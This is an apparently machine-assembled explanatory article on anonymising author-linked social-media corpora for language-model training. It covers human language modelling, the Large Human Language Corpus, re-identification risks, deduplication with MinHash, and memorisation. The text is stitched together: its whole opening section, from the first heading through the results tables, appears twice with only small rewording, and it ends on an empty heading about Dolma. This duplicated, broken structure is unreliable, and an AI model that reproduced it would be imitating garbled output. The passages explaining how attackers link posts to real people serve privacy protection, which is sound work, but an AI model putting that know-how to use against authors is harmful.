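# Anonymising social-media corpora that keep author links for language-model training

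## Why author links are kept, and what anonymisation has to hide

In a user-attributed corpus, every post carries an identifier shared by all posts from the same author. The identifier is normally a pseudonymous code that replaces the account name. Researchers build these corpora from blogs, forums, tweets and product reviews, and train language models on them so that a model can use a person's earlier posts to predict what they write next. All of an author's posts in the corpus, usually in chronological order, make up an author history.

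Most training corpora do not link posts by the same author, which helps protect privacy. Fifty harmless posts grouped under one author code can be enough to identify a person, even if each post, such as a remark about a night shift, reveals very little by itself. Anyone who builds a corpus with author links therefore needs a good reason to keep them and a way to hide the authors' identities.

### Predicting a post from its author's earlier posts

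A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In ordinary pretraining, the long first stage of training, the order of the documents carries no meaning. *Manacá-1B* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes the usual procedure, which is to join the documents end to end, mark where each one stops, and then shuffle. *DunbaaBERT* (2026), on an Urdu model, explains that shuffling is meant to avoid effects from the order of documents within a source. Two posts by the same person therefore end up far apart, and the model has no information linking them.

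Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, borrow a term from statistics for this: an ecological fallacy, here the mistake of treating texts from one person as if they were independent of each other. Their remedy is human language modelling, which Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, had defined a year earlier:

$$Pr(W_t \mid U_{1:t-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} Pr(w_{t,i} \mid w_{t,1:i-1},\, U_{1:t-1})$$

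Here $W_t$ is an author's $t$-th post in chronological order, and $w_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th of its $n$ tokens. The tokens before it in the same post are $w_{t,1:i-1}$. The "human state" $U_{1:t-1}$ is whatever the model carries over from the author's posts 1 to $t-1$. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole post. Without $U$, the formula is the one for ordinary language modelling.

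At one extreme, $U$ is the full text of everything the author wrote before. It could also be one fixed description per person, but Soni and colleagues preferred a state that changes over time, because people's moods and circumstances change. The formula doesn't require a name. Training requires a record of which posts belong together and, ideally, in which order, so a builder can discard the account name without any loss to training.

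The first model of this kind, HaRT, was a modified GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It processed an author's messages in up to eight blocks of 1,024 tokens, and after each block it updated a vector that fed into the next. Soni and colleagues trained it on Facebook and Twitter posts from about 100,000 people, each with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. On authors outside the training data, HaRT reached a perplexity of 26.11, against 48.51 for a GPT-2 trained on the same posts one at a time. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Results improved a lot when the history grew from two blocks to four, and less from four to eight. The group released only a version trained without the private Facebook posts. It withheld the other until it could verify differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about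 any one person in its training data.

Group labels, such as an author's age group, would be much easier to anonymise than author links, but one comparison suggests that they don't replace the links. In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) tried pretraining with group attributes, with individual histories and with both, and found no best approach across five tasks. Individual histories alone did better on tasks about single documents, such as detecting a writer's stance, while combining the two helped with tasks about the person, such as assessing personality.

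### The Large Human Language Corpus

The running example from here on is the Large Human Language Corpus (LHLC), which Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, built to test the idea on a bigger model. The whole corpus covers more than 150,000 authors. For their experiments they used a subset of 117,656 authors, 7.06 million documents and 889 million tokens:

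| Source | Authors | Documents (millions) | Tokens (millions) | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 30,902 | 2.276 | 208.4 | 1 |
| Reddit | 28,229 | 1.482 | 177.2 | 3 |
| Twitter | 20,135 | 2.414 | 66.0 | 3 |
| Blogs | 19,525 | 0.322 | 92.0 | 3 |
| StackExchange | 15,440 | 0.564 | 83.7 | 1 |
| Gutenberg books | 3,425 | 0.005 | 262.2 | 1 |

The amount of text per author matters for privacy. On average, a Twitter author in this subset contributes about 120 tweets, and a Reddit author contributes about 52 posts totalling some 6,300 tokens. The model also trained on the three most personal sources three times, which gives it more chances to memorise them.

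Soni and colleagues list six processing steps, in order: removing missing data, deduplication, filtering for English, text formatting (such as encoding and URLs), toxicity filtering, and anonymisation. The first five steps therefore ran on text that had not yet been anonymised. They cite a data report for the details, but the reference is redacted, and no such report appears to have been published by early December 2026. Without it, outsiders can't tell how the group defined a duplicate, which toxicity classifier it used and at what threshold, or what it did with names inside the posts. In the ethics statement, they add only that they removed user identifiers from each dataset and then checked by hand that no personally identifiable information remained, a claim examined in the section on removing personal details.

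### What the author link buys

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Soni and colleagues continued its pretraining in two ways. For HU-Llama, each author formed one training instance of up to 8,192 tokens, with their documents in chronological order where dates were available. For the control, LlamaLHLC, they used the same corpus but processed each document separately. Comparing the two models separates the effect of author context from the effect of more training text.

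They then tested the models on eight tasks. Four involve predicting a review's star rating (for films, businesses, books or electronics), two the stance or sentiment of a tweet, and two a blogger's occupation or age. The table gives the results after fine-tuning (further training on each task). Scores are weighted F1, a measure of classification accuracy out of 100, except for age, which is scored by the correlation between predicted and true age.

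| Task | Llama, no history | LlamaLHLC, no history | LlamaLHLC, with history | HU-Llama, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.40 | 66.10 | 67.70 | 67.05 |
| Business reviews | 70.93 | 70.93 | 73.56 | 73.36 |
| Book reviews | 65.32 | 67.41 | 69.12 | 69.43 |
| Electronics reviews | 65.26 | 66.44 | 68.16 | 68.22 |
| Stance | 71.37 | 73.65 | 72.41 | 70.77 |
| Sentiment | 76.44 | 76.60 | 75.77 | 75.25 |
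| Occupation | 52.45 | 51.69 | 54.17 | 57.50 |
| Age | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.915 | 0.916 |

Extra text alone (LlamaLHLC without history, compared with Llama) added about two points on book reviews and stance and one on electronics, and did little elsewhere. Supplying the author's earlier posts during fine-tuning added 1.6 to 2.6 points on each of the four review tasks and 2.5 on occupation, and raised the age correlation from 0.881 to 0.915. Results on stance and sentiment got worse, but those two tasks are a poor test of author history because the median author in them has only one document.

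The author-linked pretraining contributed much less. When both models receive the history in fine-tuning, HU-Llama clearly beats LlamaLHLC only on occupation, by 3.3 points, and does significantly worse on film reviews. I would not rely heavily on the occupation result.

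## Why author links are kept, and what anonymisation has to hide

A user-attributed corpus is a collection of texts in which every post carries an identifier shared by all posts from the same author. The identifier is normally a pseudonym, a code that replaces the account name. Researchers assemble such corpora from blogs, forums, tweets and product reviews, and train language models on them so that a model can use what someone wrote earlier to predict what that person writes next. All of one author's posts in the corpus, usually in chronological order, make up an author history.

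Most training corpora don't link posts to their authors, which makes privacy easier to protect. A stranger learns very little from a single post about a night shift, but can sometimes identify the writer from fifty harmless posts under one code. Anyone who builds a user-attributed corpus therefore needs a good reason to keep the link and a way to hide people's identities.

### Predicting a post from its author's earlier posts

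A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In ordinary pretraining, the long first stage of training, the order of the documents carries no meaning. *Manacá-1B* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a typical procedure: join the documents end to end, mark where each one stops, then shuffle. *DunbaaBERT* (2026), on an Urdu model, explains that shuffling is meant to avoid effects from the order of documents within a source. Two posts by the same person end up far apart, with nothing to indicate that they share an author.

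Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, borrow a term from statistics for this: an ecological fallacy, here the mistake of treating texts from one person as if they were independent of each other. The alternative is human language modelling, which Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, define like this:

$$Pr(W_t \mid U_{1:t-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} Pr(w_{t,i} \mid w_{t,1:i-1},\, U_{1:t-1})$$

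Here $W_t$ is an author's $t$-th post in chronological order, and $w_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th of its $n$ tokens. The tokens before it in the same post are $w_{t,1:i-1}$. $U_{1:t-1}$ is the "human state", meaning whatever the model carries over from the author's first $t-1$ posts. The probability of the whole post is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Without $U$, this is the formula for ordinary language modelling.

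At one extreme, $U$ is the full text of everything the author wrote before. It could also be one fixed description per person, but Soni and colleagues preferred a state that changes over time, because people's moods and circumstances change. The training data must show which posts belong together and, ideally, their order, but the formula doesn't require a name, so a builder can discard the account name without any loss to training.

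The first model of this kind, HaRT, was a modified GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It processed up to eight blocks of 1,024 tokens from an author's messages, and after each block updated a vector that fed into the next. Soni and colleagues trained it on Facebook and Twitter posts from about 100,000 people, each with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On authors not in its training data, HaRT reached 26.11, against 48.51 for a GPT-2 trained on the same posts one at a time. Perplexity improved a lot when the history grew from two blocks to four, and less from four to eight. The researchers released only a version trained without the private Facebook posts, and held back the other until they could verify differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits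 how much any one person's data can change the model.

Group labels, such as the author's age group, would be much easier to anonymise than author links, but evidence from one study suggests they don't replace those links. *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) compared pretraining with group attributes, with individual histories and with both, and found that no single approach was best across five tasks. Individual histories alone helped with tasks about single documents, such as detecting a writer's stance, while the combination helped with tasks about the person, such as assessing personality.

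### The Large Human Language Corpus

The running example from here on is the Large Human Language Corpus (LHLC), which Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, built to test the idea on a bigger model. The whole corpus covers more than 150,000 authors. For their experiments they used a subset of 117,656 authors, 7.06 million documents and 889 million tokens:

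| Source | Authors | Documents (millions) | Tokens (millions) | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 30,902 | 2.276 | 208.4 | 1 |
| Reddit | 28,229 | 1.482 | 177.2 | 3 |
| Twitter | 20,135 | 2.414 | 66.0 | 3 |
| Blogs | 19,525 | 0.322 | 92.0 | 3 |
| StackExchange | 15,440 | 0.564 | 83.7 | 1 |
| Gutenberg books | 3,425 | 0.005 | 262.2 | 1 |

The amount of text per author matters for privacy. On average, a Twitter author in this subset contributes about 120 tweets, and a Reddit author about 52 posts totalling some 6,300 tokens. The model also trained on the three most personal sources three times, which gives it more chances to memorise them.

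Soni and colleagues list six processing steps, in order: removing missing data, deduplication, filtering for English, text formatting (such as encoding and URLs), toxicity filtering, and anonymisation. They refer readers to a data report for the details, but the reference is redacted, and the report doesn't appear to have been published by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the group defined a duplicate, which toxicity classifier it used and at what threshold, or what it did with names inside the posts. In the ethics statement, they add only that they removed user identifiers from each dataset and then checked by hand that no personally identifiable information remained. The section on removing personal details examines that claim.

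### What the author link buys

Soni and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. For the version they call HU-Llama, each author formed one training instance of up to 8,192 tokens, with that person's documents in date order where dates were available. For the control, LlamaLHLC, they used the same corpus but processed each document on its own. Comparing the two models separates the effect of author context from the effect of having more text.

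They then tested the models on eight tasks. Four involve predicting the star rating of a review (of films, businesses, books or electronics), two the stance or sentiment of a tweet, and two a blogger's occupation or age. The table gives the models' results after fine-tuning (further training) on each task. Scores are weighted F1, a measure of classification accuracy out of 100, except for age, which is scored by the correlation between predicted and true age.

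| Task | Llama, no history | LlamaLHLC, no history | LlamaLHLC, with history | HU-Llama, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.40 | 66.10 | 67.70 | 67.05 |
| Business reviews | 70.93 | 70.93 | 73.56 | 73.36 |
| Book reviews | 65.32 | 67.41 | 69.12 | 69.43 |
| Electronics reviews | 65.26 | 66.44 | 68.16 | 68.22 |
| Stance | 71.37 | 73.65 | 72.41 | 70.77 |
| Sentiment | 76.44 | 76.60 | 75.77 | 75.25 |
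| Occupation | 52.45 | 51.69 | 54.17 | 57.50 |
| Age | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.915 | 0.916 |

Extra text alone (LlamaLHLC without history, compared with Llama) added about two points on book reviews and stance, one on electronics, and little elsewhere. Supplying the author's earlier posts during fine-tuning added 1.6 to 2.6 points on each of the four review tasks and 2.5 on occupation, and raised the age correlation from 0.881 to 0.915. Stance and sentiment results got worse, but those tasks are a poor test because their median author has a single document, which leaves hardly any history to use.

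The author-linked pretraining itself contributed much less. When both models receive the history in fine-tuning, HU-Llama clearly beats LlamaLHLC only on occupation, by 3.3 points, and does significantly worse on film reviews.

Even the occupation result is shaky. When Soni and colleagues repeated that task with two other random seeds, the gap between HU-Llama and plain Llama shrank from 5.2 points to 1.1 and 0.5. Training and test data probably overlap as well. The public blog corpus that LHLC draws on holds 681,000 posts by over 19,000 bloggers, according to *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025). The pretraining split includes 17,760 bloggers, and the occupation and age tests come from the same corpus, so HU-Llama and LlamaLHLC had very likely both processed posts by many of the people in the tests, but only HU-Llama had processed them joined by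 author.

Author-linked pretraining helps more when the model is not fine-tuned. In this setting, which takes less compute, Soni and colleagues kept the model's parameters fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its internal representations. Plain Llama then did worse with history on all six review and tweet tasks (film reviews fell from 57.99 to 55.06). HU-Llama with history beat LlamaLHLC with history on all eight tasks, by about three points on film, business and electronics reviews. But LlamaLHLC did better on reviews without history, which reduces HU-Llama's lead on the four review tasks to between 0.2 and 1.2 points. On stance, LlamaLHLC scored 69.25 from the tweet alone, so HU-Llama's lead over plain Llama (67.08 against 64.29) does not show a benefit from author context.

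HU-Llama was trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens and LlamaLHLC on documents of up to 200, so differences between them could come from the author links or from practice on long inputs. The paper has no control run on equally long sequences of posts by unrelated authors, which would separate the two effects. The group also trained only about 0.17 percent of the parameters because it lacked computing power, and it describes the full effect of this kind of pretraining as an open question.

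Two other projects offer less direct evidence. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to simulate people in conversation and found that leaving out descriptions of the speaker and situation during training worsened perplexity by 13 percent. Many of those descriptions came from a language model, so they are no substitute for real author histories. In *HumanLLM*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped posts, tweets, blogs and reviews by user. Training on the raw texts one at a time raised their model's average score on five tasks from 6.7 to 9.6 percent, while training on profiles, questions and writing-imitation exercises drawn from each user's records raised it to 27.4 percent. Part of that gain may have little to do with knowing the user, because language models wrote all seven wrong options in the imitation test and a model could score by spotting the human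 text.

There is a case for keeping author links, but it is narrower than one would infer from the perplexity figures. Most of the measured benefit comes from having the author's history available when the model does a task.

### The privacy terms, on an invented author

Suppose a corpus contains these five forum posts. The author and the town are invented, and the builder has already replaced the account name with the code u4817.

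- February: "Third night shift in a row on the dialysis ward. Living on crisps."
- April: "Anyone else in Tarnwick still without power? Nine hours now."
- June: "Boat trailer still for sale, ask for Mirel Okstad at the harbour."
- September: "Knee survived the Tarnwick half marathon, my first since turning forty. Irregardless of the time, I'm happy."
- November: "Irregardless of what the manual tells you, the valve goes in last."

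Replacing the account name with u4817 was pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying data so that a person can be named only with additional information, such as a table of codes and account names on the builder's own server. Anonymisation is a stricter standard, and these posts are far from meeting it. It requires changing the data so that no one can reasonably be expected to identify the people in it.

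The June post contains a direct identifier, a detail that names a person by itself, such as a full name, email address or account name. The other posts contain quasi-identifiers, which single out a person only in combination: a job on a dialysis ward, a town, an age of about forty, a half marathon in September. Even if the June post were deleted, an attacker could still compare the remaining posts with auxiliary data, which are text or records from outside the corpus, such as the published race results and the ward's staff page. If the results list 31 runners in their early forties, those 31 are the candidate pool, the set of known people or accounts among which the attacker looks for a match. If only one of them also appears on the staff page, the attacker can link the posts to that runner's name.

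Re-identification means linking a pseudonymous author history to a real person or to another account. Researchers measure it with precision, the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of matchable authors whom the attacker correctly identifies. Suppose an attacker works through 1,000 histories like this one, and 400 of the authors are in the candidate pool and so can be matched. If the attacker makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, precision is 90 percent (90 of 100) and recall is 22.5 percent (90 of 400). Guessing only when confident raises precision but lowers recall, so studies often report recall at a fixed precision. Low recall can still mean that many people are identified, since one percent of the authors in the LHLC training subset would be almost 1,200.

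Under European law, whether data is anonymous also depends on who holds it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. According to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026), information is anonymous if it does not relate to an individual, or if the individual is neither identified nor identifiable. An article with the same title by the law firm Sidley (2026) explains that the same dataset can therefore be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. A builder who kept the table of codes can name u4817 immediately. Someone who receives only the posts would have to work out who u4817 is, but could do so in five minutes using the race results, so withholding the table is weak protection here.

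### What helps training also helps an attacker

The formula for human language modelling has a second use. Suppose someone holds an unsigned text $W$ and wants to know whether author $a$ or author $b$ wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the text shifts the odds in favour of $a$ by the factor

$$\frac{Pr(W \mid U^{a})}{Pr(W \mid U^{b})}$$

where $U^{a}$ and $U^{b}$ are the states that a model derives from the two authors' histories. These are the same probabilities that human language modelling trains a model to estimate. If u4817's earlier posts make "irregardless" more likely in the next one, the model predicts that post better, and an attacker has a reason to think that u4817 wrote it.

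The strength of this effect is hard to judge from the published figures. HaRT's drop in perplexity amounts to about 0.9 bits per token, which would be a lot of evidence if all of it were specific to the individual. But some of it must come from things that almost any user's history would reveal, such as the usual length and tone of a tweet, and those don't distinguish $a$ from $b$.

Occupation and age are quasi-identifiers, so a model that scores better on the occupation and age tasks is better at working out from someone's posts what a careful builder would want to hide. Soni and colleagues acknowledge the risk of profiling and manipulation. Replacing the obvious private details doesn't remove that risk. Lei and colleagues had a language model swap sensitive details such as home addresses for invented ones, but a user persona printed in their paper still combines an exact age, marital status,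 an uncommon occupation and a parent's illness.

Mirel Okstad's name is an easy detail to remove, because it would help an attacker a lot and a model would learn almost nothing from it about how people write. A tendency to give harsh reviews helps predict an author's next rating but does little to identify the author, because thousands of people share it. Job, town, favourite subjects and odd spellings can help with both prediction and identification, so most of the difficult decisions in anonymising an author history concern them.

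Matches also differ in what they reveal to an attacker, which may include the original account. LHLC and similar corpora come largely from public sites, so if the cleaned text stays close to the original, an attacker may be able to trace a distinctive sentence, such as the one about the valve, back to the post. This can happen even when the text contains no personal details, and a pseudonymous identifier doesn't prevent it.

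Another is linking two accounts. Someone might notice that u4817 and a member of a sailing forum both describe the same boat, mention a bad knee and write "irregardless", and conclude that they are the same person without learning who that is. Even without a name, the link can do harm if, for example, one account is about an illness that the person discusses nowhere else. It also combines the quasi-identifiers from both accounts. The European draft treats linking as a separate problem. One of its criteria, as the law firm William Fry explains in *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, is that no record can be linked, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same individual's record in another dataset. A corpus that fails this criterion needs further analysis to establish whether the failure makes it possible to single out or identify someone in practice.

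The last outcome is naming the person, which the race results and the staff page made possible without anyone finding the account. One outcome sometimes leads to another, as when the original account displays a real name, but finding an account may not reveal who owns it. Each outcome calls for different defences. Deleting the June post would remove Mirel Okstad's name but leave the valve sentence searchable. Rewording the valve sentence would thwart the search but leave in the dialysis ward, the town and the half marathon.

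## Cleaning and deduplicating posts without damaging author histories

Most cleaning tools for training data process one document at a time. In a user-attributed corpus, every post they delete leaves a gap in someone's history, and a rule that removes a small share of posts can remove a large share of authors. Cleaning too lightly leaves posts attributed to people who didn't write them. For example, a retweet puts one person's sentence under another person's author code.

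### Posts and accounts to leave out

A corpus builder can remove empty posts immediately. Deleted posts need more care, because social-media archives often hold copies of posts that their authors later took down, and the builder should remove those too. On Reddit, when someone closes an account, their remaining posts show the placeholder "[deleted]" instead of a name, so grouping posts by name combines many people's posts under one author.

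Even a valid account name doesn't reliably identify who wrote a post. Andrews and Bishop (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, trained a model to recognise Reddit users from short runs of comments. They treated each account as one author, but noted that one person may use several accounts and several people may share one. They accepted the resulting errors as a small amount of noise. Shared accounts do more harm in a corpus built for human language modelling, because the model then learns to predict one person's posts from another's.

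To limit the effect of bots, Andrews and Bishop kept only users with 100 to 500 comments in a month. This filter is crude because it excludes a person who writes 600 comments but keeps a bot that posts ten weather reports a day. The share of an account's posts that repeat the same template is a better sign of a bot, and a builder can measure it with the near-duplicate methods below.

The minimum amount of text per author depends on how much history the model needs. HaRT's builders set a minimum for words as well as posts, which is sensible because fifty tweets contain far less text than fifty blog entries. For prolific authors, a builder can keep one unbroken run of posts instead of dropping the person. If the model reads only a limited number of tokens per author, as HU-Llama did, posts beyond that limit don't help it but do give an attacker more information for identifying the author. Builders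 have to apply the minimum again at the end, because later steps shorten many histories.

### Language, links and encoding

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe *Dolma*, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens that includes a large Reddit section. They kept documents that an automatic classifier scored at least 0.5 for being English. When they tested this filter on spoken and written English from nine countries, it recognised every document as English. That is reassuring for long documents, but a ten-word tweet full of slang gives a classifier much less evidence.

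When a corpus links posts to their authors, the builder can identify each author's main language from all their posts together, then drop a short post only if the classifier is confident that it is in another language. People who regularly write in two languages are harder to handle, because removing half their posts leaves replies that refer to things in the removed posts. A tag marking each gap at least shows that posts are missing.

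Formatting should change as little as possible. Jones, Nurse and Li (2022), in *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?*, prepared blogs and tweets for authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a text. To preserve subtle stylistic habits, they made only two changes: they removed authors' names from their posts and replaced links and user mentions with tags. A builder should also repair broken characters, but leave spelling, capitals, punctuation and emoji alone at this stage. Correcting u4817's "irregardless" would remove a clue for an attacker, but also some of what the model is supposed to learn, so that decision should be left to the privacy steps.

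Links need to be standardised before deduplication, since two copies of a post with different shortened links otherwise count as different texts. LHLC's builders deduplicated before formatting URLs and encoding, so any exact matching at that point would have missed such copies.

### Finding exact copies and near-duplicates

Exact deduplication uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code. The program computes each post's code and drops the post if that code is already on its list. Otherwise, it keeps the post and adds the code to the list. It is best to compute the code from a temporary lowercase copy with extra spaces removed, so that the corpus keeps the author's formatting.

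For very large corpora, Soldaini and colleagues used a Bloom filter, which saves memory by storing a long row of bits instead of the codes. The program switches on several bits for each text, and if all of a text's bits are already on, it treats the text as a copy. This method catches every exact copy but occasionally deletes a post that isn't a copy.

Exact matching fails as soon as one word changes. Take these two invented posts:

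- "My neighbour's cat has stolen another sandwich from the kitchen."
- "My neighbour's cat has eaten another sandwich from the kitchen."

The usual way to compare them is to break each post into overlapping word sequences, often of five words. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of sequences, their Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both:

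$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two ten-word posts that differ only in the fifth word share just one five-word sequence, "another sandwich from the kitchen". Each post has six such sequences, and five of them contain the fifth word. Together the posts have 6 + 6 − 1 = 11 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 1/11, or 0.09. A common threshold for near-duplicates is 0.8, so a builder who copies it from a web pipeline will miss this pair. In a 500-word page, changing one word in the middle affects five of 496 sequences and leaves the similarity at 0.98.

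Shorter sequences suit short posts better:

| Words per sequence | Shared | Distinct in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 0.09 |

They also produce more false matches. "I love this song so much" and "I love this game so much" share five of seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.71, though two people could easily have written them independently. The threshold therefore has to depend on post length. Exact matching is safer for posts of only a few words; a four-word post, for example, has no five-word sequences to compare.

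Comparing every pair of posts would take far too long in a corpus of millions. MinHash avoids this in four steps:

1. Break each post into its set of word sequences.
2. Apply a hash function that gives every sequence a number, and keep only the smallest number for each post. Any sequence in the two posts' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the posts agree only if they share that sequence. The chance of agreement therefore equals their Jaccard similarity.
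3. Repeat with many different hash functions. The share of functions on which two posts agree is an estimate of their similarity.
4. Divide each post's numbers into groups called bands, and compare two posts further only if they agree on every number in at least one band.

With $r$ bands of $b$ numbers each, two posts of similarity $J$ become candidates with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^b)^r$$

*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) uses 20 bands of 13 numbers to target a similarity of 0.8 in a corpus of mathematical web pages. By the formula, those settings find 99.7 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.9, about 68 percent at 0.8 and 0.2 percent at 0.5. The two cat posts, with a similarity of 0.09, have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being matched.

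A third method removes repeated passages from otherwise different documents. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps the first occurrence of a passage and cuts later matches longer than 50 tokens. LHLC's tweets average 27 tokens, so this method would leave most copied tweets in place. It can also cut the middle out of a long blog post, leaving a text that differs from what its author wrote.

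### Why duplicates matter for privacy

A language model memorises a text when training enables it to reproduce the text word for word. *Merlin* (2026) summarises two early studies of how repetition affects memorisation, both from 2022. Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling adds a roughly constant amount. In another 2022 experiment, described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models retrained on deduplicated data posed significantly lower privacy risks. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in research on memorisation.

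Near-duplicates also make it easier to detect that a passage was used in training. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted artificial 100-token passages into training data, together with altered copies. They measured how well an attacker could tell from the model's output probabilities whether a passage had been in the training data, then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. Across four models, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted as about 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still counted as 0.13 to 0.19. The effect depended mostly on shared wording, and preserving the meaning made little difference.

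The two cat posts also differ in a tenth of their words. The experiment did not test such short texts, but if its result carries over to them, the second post would count as more than half a repeat of the first for a model, while MinHash with five-word sequences scores them as almost unrelated. Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a large corpus whose builders had already deduplicated whole documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies there had on average another 3,000 near-copies with a tenth of their tokens edited.

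The problem may be worse in personal writing. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model for one pass over a million sequences from each of six sources. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. By this measure, 0.015 percent of sequences from general web text were memorised, compared with 4.1 percent from chatbot conversations and 4.6 percent from company emails. The number of copies and simple features of the text predicted well which chat and email sequences the models would memorise, which suggests that duplicated and templated text causes much of the effect. The six sources did not include social-media posts, but these also contain a lot of templated text.

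Deduplication doesn't prevent all memorisation. Borkar and colleagues could still predict memorisation after removing duplicates from their analysis, so models also memorise some texts for other reasons. When they removed the sequences with the highest predicted risk and retrained the model, memorisation fell substantially, with almost no loss in the model's usefulness.

Training on the data more than once also undoes part of the benefit of deduplication. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that the "deduplicated" models in Pythia, a family of models built for research, were trained for about 1.45 passes over their corpus, so much of the text appeared twice. HU-Llama was trained for three passes over its Reddit data, so a joke that remained in ten users' histories would have appeared 30 times.

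The number of repeats also affects a model's quality. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at a tenth of the training tokens, varied only the number of repeats, and found that an intermediate number did the most damage. In the worst case at the largest scale tested, the model did only as well as one trained on unrepeated data with about two-thirds of the computing power.

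### Whose copy to keep

When deduplicating a user-attributed corpus, which copies of a text to keep depends on who posted them. A web pipeline usually keeps one copy of each text, and it matters little which.

Within one author's history, the builder can keep the earliest version of a repost and drop the rest, since the fifth copy of an advert adds little. A greeting or sign-off that recurs in otherwise different posts is part of how someone writes, and removing every occurrence after the first would hide the habit from the model. But an unusual sign-off in 50 posts is also easy to memorise and gives an attacker a strong clue to the author's identity, so it makes sense to keep it in a few posts and cut it from the others.

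Ordinary deduplication across authors can distort their histories. If 2,000 people post the same joke, the program keeps the copy from whichever author it reads first and deletes the other 1,999. Keeping the earliest copy is less arbitrary, though its author may have copied it too. When a long text appears under many author codes, removing every copy is better, because the text reveals little about any one author and keeping it would encourage an attribution model to match people who merely shared the same text. Very short posts such as "Happy new year!" can stay, because memorising them harms nobody and deleting them would most damage the histories of people who write short posts.

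A match across platforms may reveal that two codes belong to one person. Suppose u4817 had also published the sentence about the valve on a blog in the same corpus. Removing one copy hides the link within the corpus, but someone could still find both originals by searching the web for the remaining copy. Removing both is safer and loses only one more post. This applies mainly to personal texts that appear under two or three codes, rather than jokes that thousands of people have copied.

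Retweets and quoted replies are copies that platforms create by design. Jones and colleagues removed all retweets. Andrews and Bishop instead gave their model a label showing whether each post was a tweet or a retweet, which suits a model meant to recognise an account's behaviour, since people have habits in what they share. Removal is the better default for language modelling, because training on someone else's words as the author's own teaches the model the wrong style. If a retweet comes with a comment, the builder can keep the comment and replace the retweeted text with a tag.

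Quoted text in forum replies needs the same treatment. A post that 20 people quote in full appears 21 times in the corpus, under 21 author codes. If its author later asks for its removal, deleting the original leaves 20 copies behind. Exact matching on whole posts misses these copies because each reply adds new words. The builder therefore has to use the forum's markup to strip quotations before searching for duplicates.

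### Time order and separate test authors

Human language modelling needs posts in chronological order but doesn't need their timestamps, which can help identify people. Andrews and Bishop gave their model 16 comments from the first half of a month and had it rank 111,396 users' comments from the second half to find the same author. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct author's position, where 1 is a perfect score. The model scored 0.20 from text alone, 0.48 with the names of the subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) added, and 0.52 with the hour of posting as well. A builder should therefore convert all times to one time zone, sort the posts, and replace each timestamp with the post's position in the sequence. The builder should also remove subreddit names unless there is a good reason to keep them.

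The final step is to divide the corpus into training and test data. Assigning posts at random would put most authors in both, and a good test result might then mean only that the model had learned about those particular people. Keeping all of an author's posts in the same set avoids this. Of the 111,396 users in Andrews and Bishop's test data, only 42,121 were new to the model. It scored 0.50 on those users and 0.52 overall, so the overlap made little difference in that case.

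In LHLC, the author counts for the training, development and test sets (109,667, 3,539 and 4,450) add up to the total, which suggests that no author code is in more than one set. But someone with both a blog and a Twitter account has two codes, so could still be in both the training and test sets.

Deduplication should come before the split into training and evaluation sets, as *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) recommends. Otherwise the same joke can appear in both sets under different authors, and the model's evaluation score will be inflated by text it saw in training.

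### Dolma: Reddit without authors

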